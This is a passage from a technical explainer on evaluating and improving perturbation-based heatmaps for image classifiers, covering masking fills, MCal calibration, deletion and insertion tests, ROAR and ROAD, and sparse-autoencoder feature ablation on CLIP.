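Blur reduces the bias because a blurred patch blends into its surroundings. Jain and colleagues found that the ResNet's predictions still drifted, though less than with any fill colour chosen without regard to the image. But blur removes only detail, so a blurred blue wing is still blue, and Jain and colleagues could roughly guess a photograph's label even after blurring all of it. An attribution computed with blur therefore understates the contribution of colour and coarse shape. For Sharma's aircraft, the score lost by blurring the landing gear measures only the loss of its detail, and the landing gear's true contribution may be larger.

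A generative model can fill the hole with realistic content that fits the rest of the picture. Users hope the result will look like an ordinary photograph, so that the classifier has no visible mask to react to. The more thorough version draws many fillings and averages their scores, so that v becomes the expected score given only the visible pixels. Suppose a jay's wing is hidden, and 80% of the fillings show another blue wing, with a "blue jay" score of 9, while 20% show a grey one, with a score of 4. The average is 8, so if the original score was 9, the wing gets an attribution of 1.

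With a grey square, the same wing might have received 5. The smaller number correctly measures something different, which is how much the wing adds to what its surroundings already imply. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier uses blue feathers could easily misread it, because the generator has put most of the blue back. The method also needs a second network suited to the images and, if results are averaged, many runs per mask. Sridhar and colleagues add that generated content can introduce artefacts. For example, a generator trained on few tumours may replace one with healthy tissue more often than the rest of the scan warrants.

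### Editing one property

Image-editing models can also change a single property and leave the object where it is. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, a paper for the 2026 computer-vision conference WACV, give such a model a written instruction, such as to darken a dog's fur, and raise its strength step by step. They run the classifier on every version and compute the average size of the slope:

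E|∇F| ≈ (1/n) · Σ |∇F(I_j)|,

where I_1 to I_n are the edited versions and ∇F is the slope of the output along the series, estimated from neighbouring versions. A value of 0.01 means that the output moves by about one percentage point per step. Taking absolute values prevents a rise and a later fall from cancelling out. Noise can also produce steep slopes, so they shuffle the versions 10,000 times and test whether the original order differs significantly from the shuffled ones.

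They trained one classifier on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, a second only on dark cats and light dogs, and a third only on light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur of a light dog changed the label given by both biased classifiers, while darkening the background changed no labels. Masking could not have isolated the colour in this way. The size of the slope distinguished the classifiers less clearly than the change of label did. For this dog, the slope was 0.0099 for the unbiased classifier and about 0.011 for the two biased ones. The difference was clearer when averaged over the dark cats in the test set, where the slope was 0.0015 for the unbiased classifier and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones.

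Penzel and Denzler also compared their slope with masking methods at predicting whether an edit to the fur would change a classifier's output. For the masking methods, they computed a heatmap before and after the edit and used the squared difference between the two. On the classifier trained with dark cats, the slope was right in 84% of cases, occlusion in 68%, KernelSHAP in 61% and LIME in 59%. On the unbiased classifier, all four were right in about 85% of cases, within two points of each other. The comparison heavily favours the slope, because they compute it from the classifier's outputs on the same edited images used to test it, while a heatmap doesn't directly measure how an edit changes the output.

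In a second experiment, Penzel and Denzler blended coloured patches into images of melanoma without using the editing model. Dermatologists' photographs of harmless moles often contain such patches, and a classifier can learn to treat them as a sign of health even though they are unrelated to the skin. A ResNet-18 trained on data with this bias had a slope of 0.0053, compared with 0.0006 for one trained without patches. The biased network relabelled melanomas as harmless.

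Property edits need a hypothesis, because someone has to name the property first. The editing model may also change more than the instruction asks for, and Penzel and Denzler document cases in which it failed, but anyone can check the edited picture by looking at it. Property edits have a similar aim to feature ablation. However, every layer of the network processes a property edit, whereas editing the activations carries a separate risk of producing vectors that no photograph would cause.

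### Deleting tokens or retraining the network

Deleting tokens avoids the choice of a replacement value, but it requires a transformer and the ability to change how the network runs. The hidden region also has to follow the grid of patches. For irregular segments, Jain and colleagues deleted every token that a segment touched, which removes more than the segment. A token is either present or absent, so the method doesn't work for searches that adjust a mask by gradients and need values between 0 and 1. The input also differs somewhat from the training data. A transformer trained on 196 tokens per image may now receive 98, and the position codes of the remaining tokens show where the gaps are. ViT-S worked well under these conditions, but other transformers may not.

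Another remedy is to train the network on masked images. Jain and colleagues trained new copies of both networks on images with half of the patches removed at random, which took around 20 hours per network on four graphics cards. The new ResNet kept its labels with many more patches masked than the old one did, and hiding the patches that LIME ranked highest now changed its label after fewer patches than hiding random ones. The new transformer, with its tokens deleted, behaved much as before.

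Retraining is flawed because it explains a different network. The new ResNet has different weights and may use different parts of the image from the one already in service. Remove-and-retrain, a test of explanations built on the same idea, has the same problem. Developers can avoid it by training with masks from the start and deploying that same network, as Formby and colleagues' method requires. For an existing classifier, someone would have to show that the original and retrained networks rely on the same evidence, but the explanation was meant to find out what evidence the original relies on.

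### Correcting the outputs

The remaining remedy leaves both the image and the network alone and adjusts the class scores afterwards. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that classifiers systematically give unreliable probabilities under the kinds of perturbation that explanation methods use. They study the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Sridhar and colleagues address the skew towards particular classes with a method called MCal. It takes the vector z of m class scores and computes

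R(z) = W·z + b,

where W is an m × m matrix and b a list of m offsets. If masking adds about 2 points to the "healthy" score whatever the scan shows, an offset of −2 for that class undoes the damage. The matrix can correct shifts that depend on the other scores.

To fit W and b, Sridhar and colleagues run the frozen network on a clean image and on a masked copy. They adjust W and b so that the masked copy's corrected scores give a high probability to the label the network predicted for the clean image. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution, and the fits they timed took five seconds or less. Because the bias varies with how much of the image is hidden, they fit a separate correction for each of 16 shares of hidden pixels, from 0 to 15/16.

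Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on a vision transformer with three kinds of medical image: brain MRI scans, chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, and microscope images of breast tissue from the BreakHis collection. The table gives the missingness bias they measured, averaged over the different shares of the image they hid.

| Remedy | Brain MRI | CheXpert | BreakHis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (black patches) | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
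| Mean colour | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Attention mask | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.116 | 0.165 | 0.186 |
| Vector scaling | 0.127 | 0.202 | 0.166 |
| Fine-tuning on masked images | 0.0007 | 0.0267 | 0.0219 |
| MCal | 0.0074 | 0.0088 | 0.0043 |

MCal reduced the bias by a factor of about 16 on the brain scans, 19 on the X-rays and 44 on the breast tissue. Fine-tuning did much better than MCal on the brain scans and worse on the other two collections. The comparison was uneven, though, because the fine-tuned network used one set of weights for every share, while MCal could use any of 16 corrections. In an appendix, Sridhar and colleagues report that a single correction for all shares typically does worse than retraining. Mean colour more than doubled the bias on breast tissue and nearly halved it on X-rays, so it can't be assumed to be neutral.

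Temperature scaling divides all class scores by the same number. That changes the probabilities but not which class scores highest, so it should leave this measure unchanged. The small differences in the table, such as 0.165 against 0.170, probably come from different random masks and give a rough idea of the noise. Vector scaling gives each class its own factor and offset, which is MCal with a diagonal matrix. Sridhar and colleagues recommend this simpler form when there are many classes, since a full correction for ImageNet would have 1,001,000 numbers to fit and could easily overfit. But vector scaling increased the bias on two of the three collections. This may reflect how they fitted it for the comparison, but MCal's success with a handful of medical classes is weak evidence that it would work on ImageNet. The image experiments also don't include a convolutional network, the type with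 the worst bias in Jain and colleagues' tests.

The attention mask makes the transformer ignore hidden patches in every layer, which has the same effect as deleting their tokens. Jain and colleagues found that this removed the bias almost completely. In the table, it lowers the bias slightly on two collections and raises it on the brain scans, from 0.118 to 0.140. The mask may have helped less here because Sridhar and colleagues began with a transformer and black patches, which already drifted far less than the ResNet on ImageNet, so there was less bias to remove.

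The measure may also count correct predictions as bias. The brain scans have four classes, three kinds of tumour and "no tumour". If all four were equally common and the masks hid the tumour in 30% of the tumour scans, a faultless classifier would label 47.5% of all scans "no tumour" and get a bias of 0.118, the same value as the uncorrected transformer. ImageNet has no class for "nothing there", so a drift towards mazes and crossword puzzles is easier to recognise as an artefact. Hidden tumours can't explain all of the skew towards "no tumour" on the brain scans, because it persisted when Sridhar and colleagues left the central patches unmasked, where a tumour is most likely to be. But that check provides little evidence about the attention mask, and some of the 0.140 bias measured with that mask may be the correct response to scans with no visible tumour.

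Sridhar and colleagues conclude from MCal's results that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the outputs, not a deep flaw in the network. The corrected scores also gave more accurate labels on masked images, which supports this conclusion. However, a heatmap made with MCal explains the network and its correction together, and the classifier in use has no correction. When MCal uses separate corrections for different shares of hidden patches, a single attribution can compare outputs from two different functions, one fitted for the nearly complete image and another for the image with half its patches hidden.

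A more serious doubt is that MCal is trained to restore the clean image's label even when the mask has hidden the decisive evidence. If the only tumour in a scan lies under a black patch, the target is still "tumour". MCal takes only the class scores as input, so it has to move this scan's scores in the same direction as those of a scan with a visible tumour and similar scores. That may shrink the score drop that should have revealed the tumour's importance.

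Sridhar and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP explanations improved on the corrected network, using two measures. The first is how much confidence remains when only the highest-ranked patches are visible. MCal trains for almost exactly that, so this measure would be expected to improve even if the ranking stayed the same. The second is how much confidence is lost when the highest-ranked patches are hidden. This loss fell, which they count as greater robustness, but when judging an explanation, a smaller loss could equally mean that those patches mattered less. In selected brain scans, LIME gave less importance to border patches after the correction, which is plausible, since tumours seldom lie there. Showing that the new ranking is closer to what the original network depends on would require a test that doesn't itself rely on masked images.

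## Testing explanations by deleting and inserting pixels

Researchers use masking to judge heatmaps as well as to make them. If a heatmap correctly ranks the pixels in a photo of a blue jay, hiding the highest-ranked pixels should lower the "blue jay" score faster than hiding others. This test works for any heatmap, including those computed from gradients or attention, so it can compare very different methods. However, the faults of masking also affect the comparison, even when the heatmaps were made without it.

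### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two standard tests together with RISE. For the deletion curve, the experimenter replaces pixels step by step, starting with those with the highest attribution, and records the class's probability at each step. The class score would also work, but a probability keeps the area under the curve between 0 and 1. With a good heatmap, the curve falls steeply and the area under it is small.

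Suppose the probability is 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 when 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels are gone. Joining these points with straight lines gives four strips, each a quarter wide, with a total area of

0.25 · (0.9/2 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0/2) = 0.3125.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the area as the average probability over all steps after the first removal, which here gives (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.2. The two rules differ by (first value − last value)/(2 · number of steps). The difference is 0.1125 with four steps but only 0.009 with 50, so the choice hardly matters for a curve with many steps.

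The insertion curve shows how the classifier's score changes as pixels are added back to an empty image, such as a black or blurred one, starting with the most important. With a good heatmap, the curve rises early, so the area under it is large.

Inserting only the top 30% of an image's pixels gives the same image as deleting the bottom 70%. An insertion curve read backwards is therefore a deletion curve in which the least important pixels are deleted first. In that order, a good heatmap produces a flat curve that drops only near the end. So whether a steep deletion curve indicates a good heatmap depends on which pixels were deleted first.

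### Random orders and clean confidence

An area means little by itself, because the best possible value depends on the image and the classifier. Suppose an image has four equal parts, only A and B affect the score, and a heatmap correctly ranks them first. In the redundant case, where either part is enough for a score of 1, the deletion area is 0.375. In the joint case, where the classifier needs both, it is 0.125. Deleting the four parts in random order gives average areas of 0.708 and 0.292, respectively. On average, a random order in the joint case therefore gets a better (lower) deletion area than a perfect heatmap in the redundant case. Heatmaps can instead be compared by how far each improves on random orders for the same image and classifier. Insertion tests on sparse features need the same control.

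*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much this matters when the classifiers differ. Zhang pruned DeiT-III, a vision transformer, by setting 70% or 90% of its weights to zero, then trained it briefly to recover accuracy. The heatmaps' deletion areas fell, which would normally count as an improvement. But the area for a random pixel order also fell, from 0.394 for the original network to 0.317 at 70% pruning and 0.093 at 90%. The heatmaps' advantage over random orders shrank from 0.18 to 0.14 and then to 0.01. At 90% pruning, the network's confidence dropped whichever pixels were deleted, so almost any heatmap would have had a small deletion area.

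The area under the curve also depends on the classifier's confidence on the clean image. Brief further training without pruning raised DeiT-III's average confidence on clean images from 0.78 to 0.89, which raised the whole curve. To correct for this, Zhang divided each area by the confidence on the clean image. The table gives the changes as effect sizes, meaning the average change per image divided by its standard deviation. Positive numbers indicate apparently better heatmaps.

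| Change to the network | Insertion | Insertion ÷ confidence | Deletion | Deletion ÷ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training, no pruning | +0.73 | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| Pruning to 70%, compared with further training alone | −0.29 | −0.09 | +0.29 | +0.22 |

Most of the apparent gain in insertion from further training disappears after the division. For deletion, the division makes the training look better, because higher confidence had raised the area under the curve and hidden a faster relative fall. Both columns are needed to judge the effect of the training fairly.

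For a single image and classifier, the division doesn't change how the heatmaps rank, because it divides every area by the same number. It matters when comparing networks or averaging over images with very different confidence. It doesn't correct for fragility, because two networks that both start at 0.9 may differ greatly in how well they tolerate a few missing pixels. Detecting that difference still requires deleting pixels in a random order.

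### Changing the replacement value

Deletion and insertion tests have the same problems as masking, including missingness bias. Half of each curve comes from images in which most of the pixels are missing, where the filling may affect the classifier's output more than the remaining parts of the photograph do. One defense of the tests is that they use the same filling for every heatmap, so the bias may raise or lower all the areas under the curves together and leave the ranking of methods unchanged.

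Schinagl and colleagues explained the predictions of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They repeated the tests, filling in the missing pixels with black, the mean colour or a blurred copy of the image. The table shows six of their ten sets of heatmaps. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients, and TIS runs the transformer on subsets of its tokens. MDA searches each image for an order of patches that gives good deletion and insertion areas. AHA, their own method, trains a separate network to produce heatmaps with good areas, and its refined version adjusts that network for three further steps on the image being explained.

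| Method | Deletion: black | Mean | Blur | Insertion: black | Mean | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 | 0.280 | 0.323 | 0.456 | 0.488 | 0.550 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.175 | 0.227 | 0.506 | 0.543 | 0.614 |
| MDA | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.192 | 0.577 | 0.601 | 0.656 |
| TIS | 0.121 | 0.133 | 0.173 | 0.598 | 0.628 | 0.688 |
| AHA | 0.120 | 0.133 | 0.162 | 0.569 | 0.599 | 0.666 |
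| AHA, refined | 0.108 | 0.118 | 0.139 | 0.601 | 0.636 | 0.710 |

Changing the filling hardly affects the ranking. Among all ten sets, only neighbours swap places, such as MDA and AHA on insertion with blur. The areas change a lot, though. TIS's insertion area rises by 0.091 when blur replaces black, about twice the gap between the best and fifth-best methods with black. Areas from papers that used different fillings are therefore not comparable, even though each paper's ranking may be sound.

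This result is more encouraging for the test than the earlier LIME experiment, in which changing the colour of the mask gave almost unrelated lists of important patches for a ResNet. In that experiment the colour affected how LIME made its explanations, whereas here the heatmaps stayed the same and only the test's filling changed. The classifier here was also a transformer, which reacts less to masks than a convolutional network does, so the test may be less stable on a convolutional network. The three fillings may also agree because they share a fault.

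### Mask shapes, ROAR and ROAD

Deletion and insertion tests can both mislead when the mask follows an object's outline, because the classifier may recognize the class from the silhouette. In a deletion test, the silhouette can keep the probability high even though the heatmap highlighted the right pixels. In an insertion test, the outline of the visible region can raise the probability before much of the object has been inserted.

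In 2019, Hooker and colleagues introduced a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", designed to avoid testing a classifier on masked images unlike those it was trained on. For each explanation method, they replaced the highest-ranked share of pixels in every training and test image with the mean colour. They trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Because this network was trained on masked images, a loss of accuracy was more likely to come from the missing content. By this measure, many popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, two of the methods that combine several noisy gradient maps, clearly did better.

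Deletion tests which pixels an existing classifier depends on. Because ROAR retrains the network, it instead tests which pixels hold information that a new network can't obtain from the rest of the image, and the results can differ completely. For example, suppose a heatmap correctly marks the coloured patches that the earlier skin-lesion classifier took as a sign of health. A new network trained without those patches may learn to look at the lesion and do just as well. ROAR would then count the heatmap as a failure, even though the heatmap marked exactly what the original classifier used.

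The mask's shape makes this worse. Masking a coloured patch leaves a flat area of the same size, and the new network can learn that such areas mean "harmless". Ordinary deletion also reveals the patch's shape, but retraining lets a network learn from it. ROAR's poor results for popular methods are therefore weak evidence that those methods misdescribe the networks they explain. The test also takes a lot of compute, since it requires training new networks for every method and every fraction of pixels removed.

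Rong, Leemann and colleagues addressed both problems in 2022 with ROAD, "remove and debias". They argued that information in the mask's shape can strongly affect the results of such tests. ROAD keeps the original network and replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the edge of the hole harder to see. Schinagl and colleagues describe this as "noisy linear imputation". Rong and colleagues found that the rankings of explanation methods then depended less on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first, and that ROAD needed only a small fraction of ROAR's computation.

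ROAD thus goes back to testing what the existing classifier depends on. Its filling still has limits similar to those of blur, because it turns a large hole into an unusually smooth area with the colours found at the hole's edge.

### Circularity

The test may also favour explanation methods that mask pixels. If a classifier overreacts to grey squares on snow, an occlusion map made with grey squares will mark the snow as important, and a deletion test that fills pixels with grey will seem to confirm this, because the same artefact produces both results.

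Supporters can answer that faithfulness concerns how the output responds to changes in the image, so a method that measures those responses should do well. This is a fair answer for predicting what the classifier will do with masked images, but less convincing for learning what it uses in an ordinary photograph, which is what most people expect a heatmap to show.

Masking alone doesn't guarantee a good result. ViT-CX also scores patches by masking, but when Schinagl and colleagues explained the classes that ViT-B/16 had predicted, it came eighth out of ten on deletion and seventh on insertion with each of the three fillings. AHA was trained directly on the insertion and deletion test, and much of its advantage seems specific to that test. On a set of 5,000 images, the unrefined AHA reached a difference between insertion and deletion areas of 0.716, compared with 0.565 for TIS. With ROAD,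 on the same images, AHA scored 0.555 and TIS 0.543. The two scales may not be equivalent, but relative to its lead over ViT-CX, AHA's lead over TIS fell from about two thirds to about an eighth.

The results for MDA also suggest that the choice of filling affects how methods rank. Under the procedure used by MDA's developers, which uses a blur adapted to each image for insertion, MDA had an insertion area of 0.856 and TIS had 0.761. In the broader test with three fillings, MDA scored lower than TIS, with 0.611 against 0.638. The images also differed, because the developers' procedure selects ones that the classifier labels with high confidence, so the filling may not explain the whole reversal.

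A more awkward result is that heatmaps made for one network can score well on another. Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA on ViT-B/32 and used its heatmaps to explain a related transformer, ViT-B/16. The difference between insertion and deletion was 0.650, which is 91% of what AHA achieved when trained on ViT-B/16 and higher than the 0.624 from MDA's search on ViT-B/16 itself. Schinagl and colleagues suggest that the networks rely on similar evidence, which may be right, but a heatmap that merely finds the main object would also score well, whatever the network had learned. Their additional check against hand-drawn object outlines can't distinguish between these explanations, because heatmaps that find the object do well on it too.

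Adding a known feature to the training pictures gives a cleaner test, because the experimenters then know what the network has learned to use without having to delete pixels. The same researchers added a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses and trained a ViT-B/16 further until it correctly labelled every test picture of sunglasses with the circle. AHA, trained on the unaltered network, at first highlighted ordinary features of the class. After up to five refinement steps on the new network, it highlighted the circle. The researchers show only examples and do not report how often AHA found the circle.

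### Occlusion as the baseline

Formby and colleagues used occlusion as the baseline for their learned masks. They took 500 random ImageNet photographs, divided the pixels of each into 50 groups by importance, and replaced missing pixels with noise that had the same mean and spread as the photograph. The areas were close:

| Heatmap | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 57.20% | 18.66% |
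| Learned masks | 57.46% | 16.01% |

Formby and colleagues report that their masks beat occlusion on both measures. For insertion, the lead is only 0.26 percentage points, and they give no margin of error. If the difference between the two methods had a standard deviation of 20 points across images, an average over 500 images would have a standard error of 0.9 points, so a lead of 0.26 could easily be due to chance. The deletion lead of 2.65 points would be harder to attribute to chance.

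Occlusion's curves were steeper at the start, and the learned masks overtook it only after about 20% of the pixels had been removed or added. On insertion, occlusion moved ahead again after about 60%. Occlusion was better at finding the few most important pixels, probably because the masks have values close to 0 or 1 by design and barely rank the pixels within the visible region. For someone who looks only at the brightest part of a heatmap, the first fifth of the curve matters more than the total area, which weights every step equally.

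The choice of classifier favoured the masks. Formby and colleagues tested both methods on the network they had trained together with the mask generator. During that training, the network had learned to classify images masked with the same kind of noise, and to represent them much as it represents the full photographs. This makes the noise less disruptive, which benefits both methods. But the network had also learned to classify images from the regions that the generator's masks leave visible, which helps only the masks. Since occlusion nearly tied without this advantage, it looks like a fairly strong baseline. A comparison on an ordinary network could use the same noise and photographs, although the learned masks would then explain a classifier they were not trained with.

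### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness with two correlations instead of areas. They compared 13 explanation methods on 1,000 photographs and eight networks, one convolutional and the others transformers or hybrids, leaving out two attention-based methods where they did not apply. For the faithfulness correlation, they changed 20 random sets of 224 pixels in each image, one set at a time, and checked whether sets with higher total attribution caused larger changes in the output.

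The correlations averaged between −0.072 and +0.085, and a test across the eight networks found no consistent difference between methods (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the standard version of this measure can't rank explanations. This is unsurprising given the design, because a set of 224 pixels is less than half a percent of a 224 × 224 image, so most sets will barely affect the output. If there were no real relationship, correlations calculated from 20 pairs of numbers would vary from image to image with a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the observed standard deviation was typically 0.234.

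However, averaging over 1,000 independent images should reduce that noise to about 0.007, and several reported averages are much further from zero. There may be small real differences that change from network to network. The errors may also not have been independent, for instance if the fixed random seed selected the same pixels in every image. Either way, the result is not evidence that all 13 methods are equally faithful.

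The other measure, the faithfulness estimate, is closer to deletion because it hides 448 pixels at a time in order of attribution. It separated the methods somewhat better, but the differences fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). The rankings changed with the network. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on the convolutional ResNet-50 and −0.093 on a transformer called MaxViT. Averaged over the eight networks, plain gradients scored highest (0.137), ahead of RISE (0.109) and occlusion (0.079), and LIME scored lowest (−0.066). Any built-in advantage that masking methods may have in masking tests was too small to rank them first here.

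LIME's result may be partly due to how the benchmark prepared the heatmaps. Nishankar and colleagues removed the sign of every attribution, so a segment that strongly lowers the class score counts as highly important. Hiding that segment raises the score, which the test counts as an error even though the explanation was correct. Removing the sign also affects occlusion wherever covering a region helps the classifier. Deletion and insertion need the sign because the order is supposed to run from the strongest support for a class to the strongest evidence against it.

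## How sparse features are found and edited

Masking pixels can hide a blue jay's wing but can't remove only its color. To remove "blue" from the network's activations, an experimenter first has to find what represents it. The obvious candidate is a single neuron, one of the 768 numbers in an activation vector.

### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) looked at the images that most strongly activated individual neurons of CLIP and found mixtures of subjects. The usual explanation is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons, so the properties have to share neurons. Elhage and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name superposition, and Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025)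 repeat it in *Beyond Interpretability*.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and represents "blue" by the direction d₁ = (1, 0) and "black bars" by the direction d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A patch with blue at strength 0.6 and no bars sets the first neuron to 0.6, and so does a patch with bars at strength 1 and no blue. The first neuron responds to both properties even though each has its own direction, so setting it to zero would remove all of the blue and part of the bars.

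With two directions and two neurons, simple algebra still recovers both strengths. Adding a third direction makes that impossible, because many combinations of three strengths give the same vector. The overlap does little harm as long as each patch shows only a few of the properties. A sparse autoencoder relies on this assumption and looks for a combination with few active directions.

### Encoder, decoder and training loss

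An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x (no longer an image) and computes a list of strengths,

f = max(0, W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc).

The decoder rebuilds the vector from these strengths:

x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n.

Here f_i is the strength of feature i and d_i is its direction, one column of the decoder's matrix. W_enc, b_enc and b_dec are also learned, and b_dec starts as the average activation vector. The ReLU step, which takes the maximum with zero, sets negative strengths to zero. In the SAE that Stevens and colleagues trained on CLIP, x has 768 numbers and n is 24,576, so there are 32 directions for every neuron.

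Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i.

The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. Total strength stands in for the number of active features, which doesn't respond to small changes in the strengths and so gives training no gradient. An SAE could halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling the length of every direction and halving every strength. Stevens and colleagues prevent this by rescaling each direction to length 1 after every update. They tried three values of λ and chose between them by inspecting the resulting features.

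Joseph and colleagues also trained Top-K SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features (64, 128 or 256) active for each vector and need no sparsity penalty.

In the two-neuron layer, take a patch with x = (3, 1) and set all offsets to zero. Let the encoder compute "blue" as the first neuron minus the second, and "bars" as the second neuron alone. The strengths are then 2 and 1, and the decoder returns

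x̂ = 2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

The encoder subtracts the second neuron's activation so that bars alone don't activate the "blue" feature. A patch with only bars, x = (0.6, 0.8), gets −0.2 for "blue", which ReLU turns into 0.

The reconstruction differs from x by (0.4, 0.2). Strengths of 2.25 and 1.25 would reconstruct x exactly, but their total loss is higher because the penalty increases with strength. With λ = 0.8, the loss is 0.2 + 0.8 · 3 = 2.6 for strengths of 2 and 1, and 0 + 0.8 · 3.5 = 2.8 for the exact strengths. SAEs trained with this penalty therefore tend to underestimate how strongly a feature is present.

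Training produces numbered directions without names. In Stevens and colleagues' interface, a user marks some patches of a photograph, such as the jay's wing. The software encodes those patches, adds up each feature's strength across them, and shows the images that most activate each of the strongest features. A person then names each feature by deciding what its images have in common. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The pictures that activated it share no single shape or colour that a mask could cover. Example images alone can't establish whether a name chosen this way is correct.

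"Sparse" is a relative term. Joseph and colleagues found that 300 to 700 of their SAE's 49,152 features were active on a typical image patch, compared with 20 to 50 on a word fragment in the language model GPT-2. Removing one feature from a patch therefore leaves hundreds of others active, and some may carry related information.

### The six-step edit

Stevens and colleagues edit a feature in six steps. Suppose the class score for "blue jay" in the two-neuron example is the first neuron plus half of the second, giving weights of (1, 0.5). The experimenter wants to remove "blue".

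1. Encode the vector and reconstruct it: f = (2, 1) and x̂ = (2.6, 0.8).
2. Record the reconstruction error: e = x − x̂ = (0.4, 0.2).
3. Change the feature: f′ = (0, 1).
4. Decode the changed strengths: x̂′ = (0.6, 0.8).
5. Add the error back: x′ = x̂′ + e = (1, 1).
6. Run the rest of the network on x and on x′ and compare the outputs. The score falls from 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Most of this cancels out. Since e = x − x̂, the edited vector is

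x′ = x + (x̂′ − x̂).

The two reconstructions share the same offset b_dec and differ only in feature i, which contributes f_i d_i to x̂ and nothing to x̂′. So

x′ = x − f_i d_i.

In the example, this is (3, 1) − 2 · (1, 0) = (1, 1). The decoder's other 24,575 directions have no effect on the edit. The encoder affects the edit only by setting f_i, the amount to subtract.

If the class score is a weighted sum with weights w, as it is here, ablating the feature lowers the score by f_i (w · d_i), in this case 2 · 1 = 2. A feature can therefore matter little to a class because it is barely active or because its direction hardly affects that class's score. When further layers follow the edit, as in Stevens and colleagues' experiments, the effect also depends on those layers, and the formula is no longer exact.

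Adding the error back matters because reconstruction alone can damage a classifier. In the example, skipping step 5 would give a score of 1 instead of 1.5, and that extra half-point drop would come from the SAE's inaccuracy rather than from removing "blue". The damage can be much larger on real data. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced only CLIP's final class token with its reconstruction, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.2% on CIFAR-100 images, from 51.8% to 48.1% on a bird collection, and from 56.6% to 36.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. An experiment that leaves the error out can still be valid if it compares the edited reconstruction with an unedited one, as Sharma did for the aircraft classifier.

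The error can also contain some of the feature. The exact strength of "blue" was 2.25, and the edit removed only 2, so the edited vector (1, 1) still contains blue at strength 0.25. Adding the error back keeps everything the SAE failed to capture, including the rest of the property being tested. A small effect after ablation can mean that the classifier doesn't depend on the property or that the SAE captured too little of it.

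### Ablation and amplification

The same derivation covers any new strength v:

x′ = x + (v − f_i) d_i.

Ablation sets v to 0. Amplification multiplies the existing strength by a factor γ above 1, so the change is (γ − 1) f_i d_i. Tripling "blue" in the example gives (7, 1) and raises the score from 3.5 to 7.5. Multiplication leaves an absent feature at zero, but setting v to a fixed nonzero value can switch it on.

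Ablation is better suited to explaining a particular prediction, since it removes only what the SAE found in that image. Amplification shows how the later layers would respond to more of a feature, which is useful for control, but large values increase the risk of unnatural activation vectors. Ablation carries some of this risk too, since a typical blue jay vector with the blue removed may also be unusual.

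Chatzoudis and colleagues amplify every active feature of CLIP's class token at once and add the change to the original vector, which preserves the reconstruction error. This raised accuracy by 3.45 percentage points on CIFAR-100, 0.93 on the bird dataset and 1.50 on Tiny-ImageNet, without using labels or retraining CLIP. The gain is weak evidence about individual features because, as they show, amplifying everything amounts to pushing the vector further from the average vector, apart from a term for the SAE's error. Their main comparisons don't include a version that does this without an SAE, which would show how much the features themselves contribute.

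The method also depends on how well the SAE fits the images. With one SAE trained on all three collections, accuracy on the birds fell to 48.8%, below unedited CLIP's accuracy. On an unseen collection of aircraft, accuracy fell from 24.9% to 18.6%.

### One position or all of them

The experimenter also has to decide where to edit. Subtracting "blue feathers" from one patch of the wing leaves the feature in the neighbouring patches. If one blue patch is enough for a high score, the score will hardly move, just as hiding one of two strawberries changes nothing. Averaging can shrink the effect further. The aircraft classifier, for example, averages 49 positions before it computes the scores, so an edit at one position changes the average by only 1/49 of the edit's size.

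Editing every position avoids this redundancy. The edit still changes only the positions where the feature is active, because ablation subtracts f_i d_i, which is zero elsewhere. Stevens and colleagues showed this with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without text, and a linear layer that labels each patch. When they suppressed a "sand" feature in all patches of a beach scene, the labels of the sand patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", and the other labels stayed almost the same. In a street scene, suppressing a "car" feature removed the cars and also a van, so a feature may be active on more than its name suggests.

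Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, also subtracts the feature from every token. Li finds that between 12% and 70% of ablations, depending on the setting, have nearly the same effect when repeated with the matching feature from an SAE trained from a different random start.

Ablating a feature at all positions tests whether the classifier depends on a property anywhere in the image, while an occlusion map tests whether it depends on all the content at one location. A fair comparison has to cover the same positions with both methods, for instance by masking every patch where the feature is active or by editing the feature only inside the mask.

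### Blue jays without the blue

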